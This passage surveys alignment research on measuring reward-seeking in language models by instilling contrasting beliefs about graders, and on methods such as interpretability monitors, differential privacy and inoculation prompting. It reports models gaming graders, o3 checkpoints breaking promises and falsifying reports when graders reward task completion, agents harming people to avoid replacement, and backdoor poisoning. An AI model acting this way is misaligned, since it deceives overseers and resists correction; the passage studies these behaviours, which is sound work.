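A more direct way to test a supposed reason for a behaviour is to change the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply this test to reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an extreme example. When a user asked a model for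 a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one case, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. These documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the models could not copy the behaviour from them.

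Teaching a model only what the grader wants would also be ambiguous, because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader and another authority wanted opposite things. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain style and the developer prefers the alternative, while a second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is $r_1 - r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of the first and second copies' outputs in that style. If the style is double quotation marks, and the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

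To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, which stood for the developer. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method still detected the effect of the training. This suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. In two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to take shortcuts, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

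The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gaps in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

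| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise in most runs once it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, but an evaluator who saw only the 9% would think it fairly honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

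The experiment shows that researchers can get evidence about a reason even when a model's ordinary outputs do not reveal it. They directly measured how a model responds to further training, as relearning tests do for latent abilities. Two models could give the same answer to every prompt and still respond differently to training on the documents, so a reason in this sense is not purely behavioural. It is also not data-relative, because it belongs to the model whatever data produced it.

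The o3 results come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the model may not be a reward-seeker or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough.

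### Broader inputs and the student's own outputs

A supervisor can test and train a model on a broader range of inputs, or search for failures by using each answer to choose the next question. Both methods address how the model behaves on inputs it has not yet seen. Searching is especially useful for rare failures, which random sampling easily misses. But a search is unlikely to find a secret trigger if the model's other answers contain no clue to it.

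Training on broader inputs does less to shape a model's reasons for its outputs. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will also score well on the new inputs, so training has nothing to correct. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training can even make reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on 1,000 similar tasks, one habit can earn the reward on all of them. If the tasks all differ, a habit that suits only one task is reinforced once, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced 1,000 times.

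However, working out what the user wants is just as general a strategy, so variety alone gives no reason to expect a model to try to satisfy the grader rather than the user. Satisfying the grader has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so a developer who broadens training also has to grade it accurately.

On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own outputs, also covers new situations that the student's outputs lead to. It can therefore correct mistakes that a fixed transfer set would not include. But it doesn't cover situations that never arise in training, and it doesn't show the teacher why the student produced an output. Nor does it remove traces of training data. In the membership tests described earlier, students that trained on more of their own text revealed more about their teachers' data.

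### Examining the model and constraining its training

A model's internal activity can provide evidence about its reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. In the first, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so this is weak evidence of a motive. The second finding is stronger evidence because researchers intervened on the model. When they suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

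A developer can also train a model to explain its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a model that was trained this way on one set of exam questions while it learned unrelated behaviour from gibberish data. It could explain the new behaviour accurately, although its training included no explanations of it. Such explanations are useful where researchers can check them against what the model does. But a model that seeks reward might learn to give whatever explanation it expects a grader to like.

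A model's internal activity can also reveal traces of its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases this activity so strongly that simple tools can help identify the subject. Such tools could expose the advertisements behind a drug recommendation if the developer had fine-tuned the model on them. They would not prove that a particular patient's record was absent from the training data, because training on different data can produce a nearly identical network.

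A developer can limit traces of individual records by constraining the training procedure with differential privacy. The guarantee covers every set of models that training might produce, so it also limits any disposition that depends on a single record. Suppose a procedure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. With $\varepsilon = 2$, one poisoned document can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 100,000, apart from the $\delta$ term. The guarantee offers practically no protection against 100 poisoned documents, and most dispositions probably depend on far more than one document.

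Private training can guarantee a limit on each record's influence because each record contributes separately to the model's parameters. It is hard to see how a developer could get a similar guarantee about a model's motives, since a motive makes no separate contribution that the developer could limit.

Developers can still change the training procedure to make a model more likely to behave well for good reasons. One option is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy its developer. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked in an Anthropic study of models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to take shortcuts: inoculation prompting, preventing the shortcuts, and using more varied safety training.

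Another option is to train the model on documents that teach the intended reasons before showing it examples, as in the cheese experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested this on agents that discovered they might be replaced and could cause harm to prevent it. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

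The method may not work for every model or kind of document. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in similar situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned behaviour.
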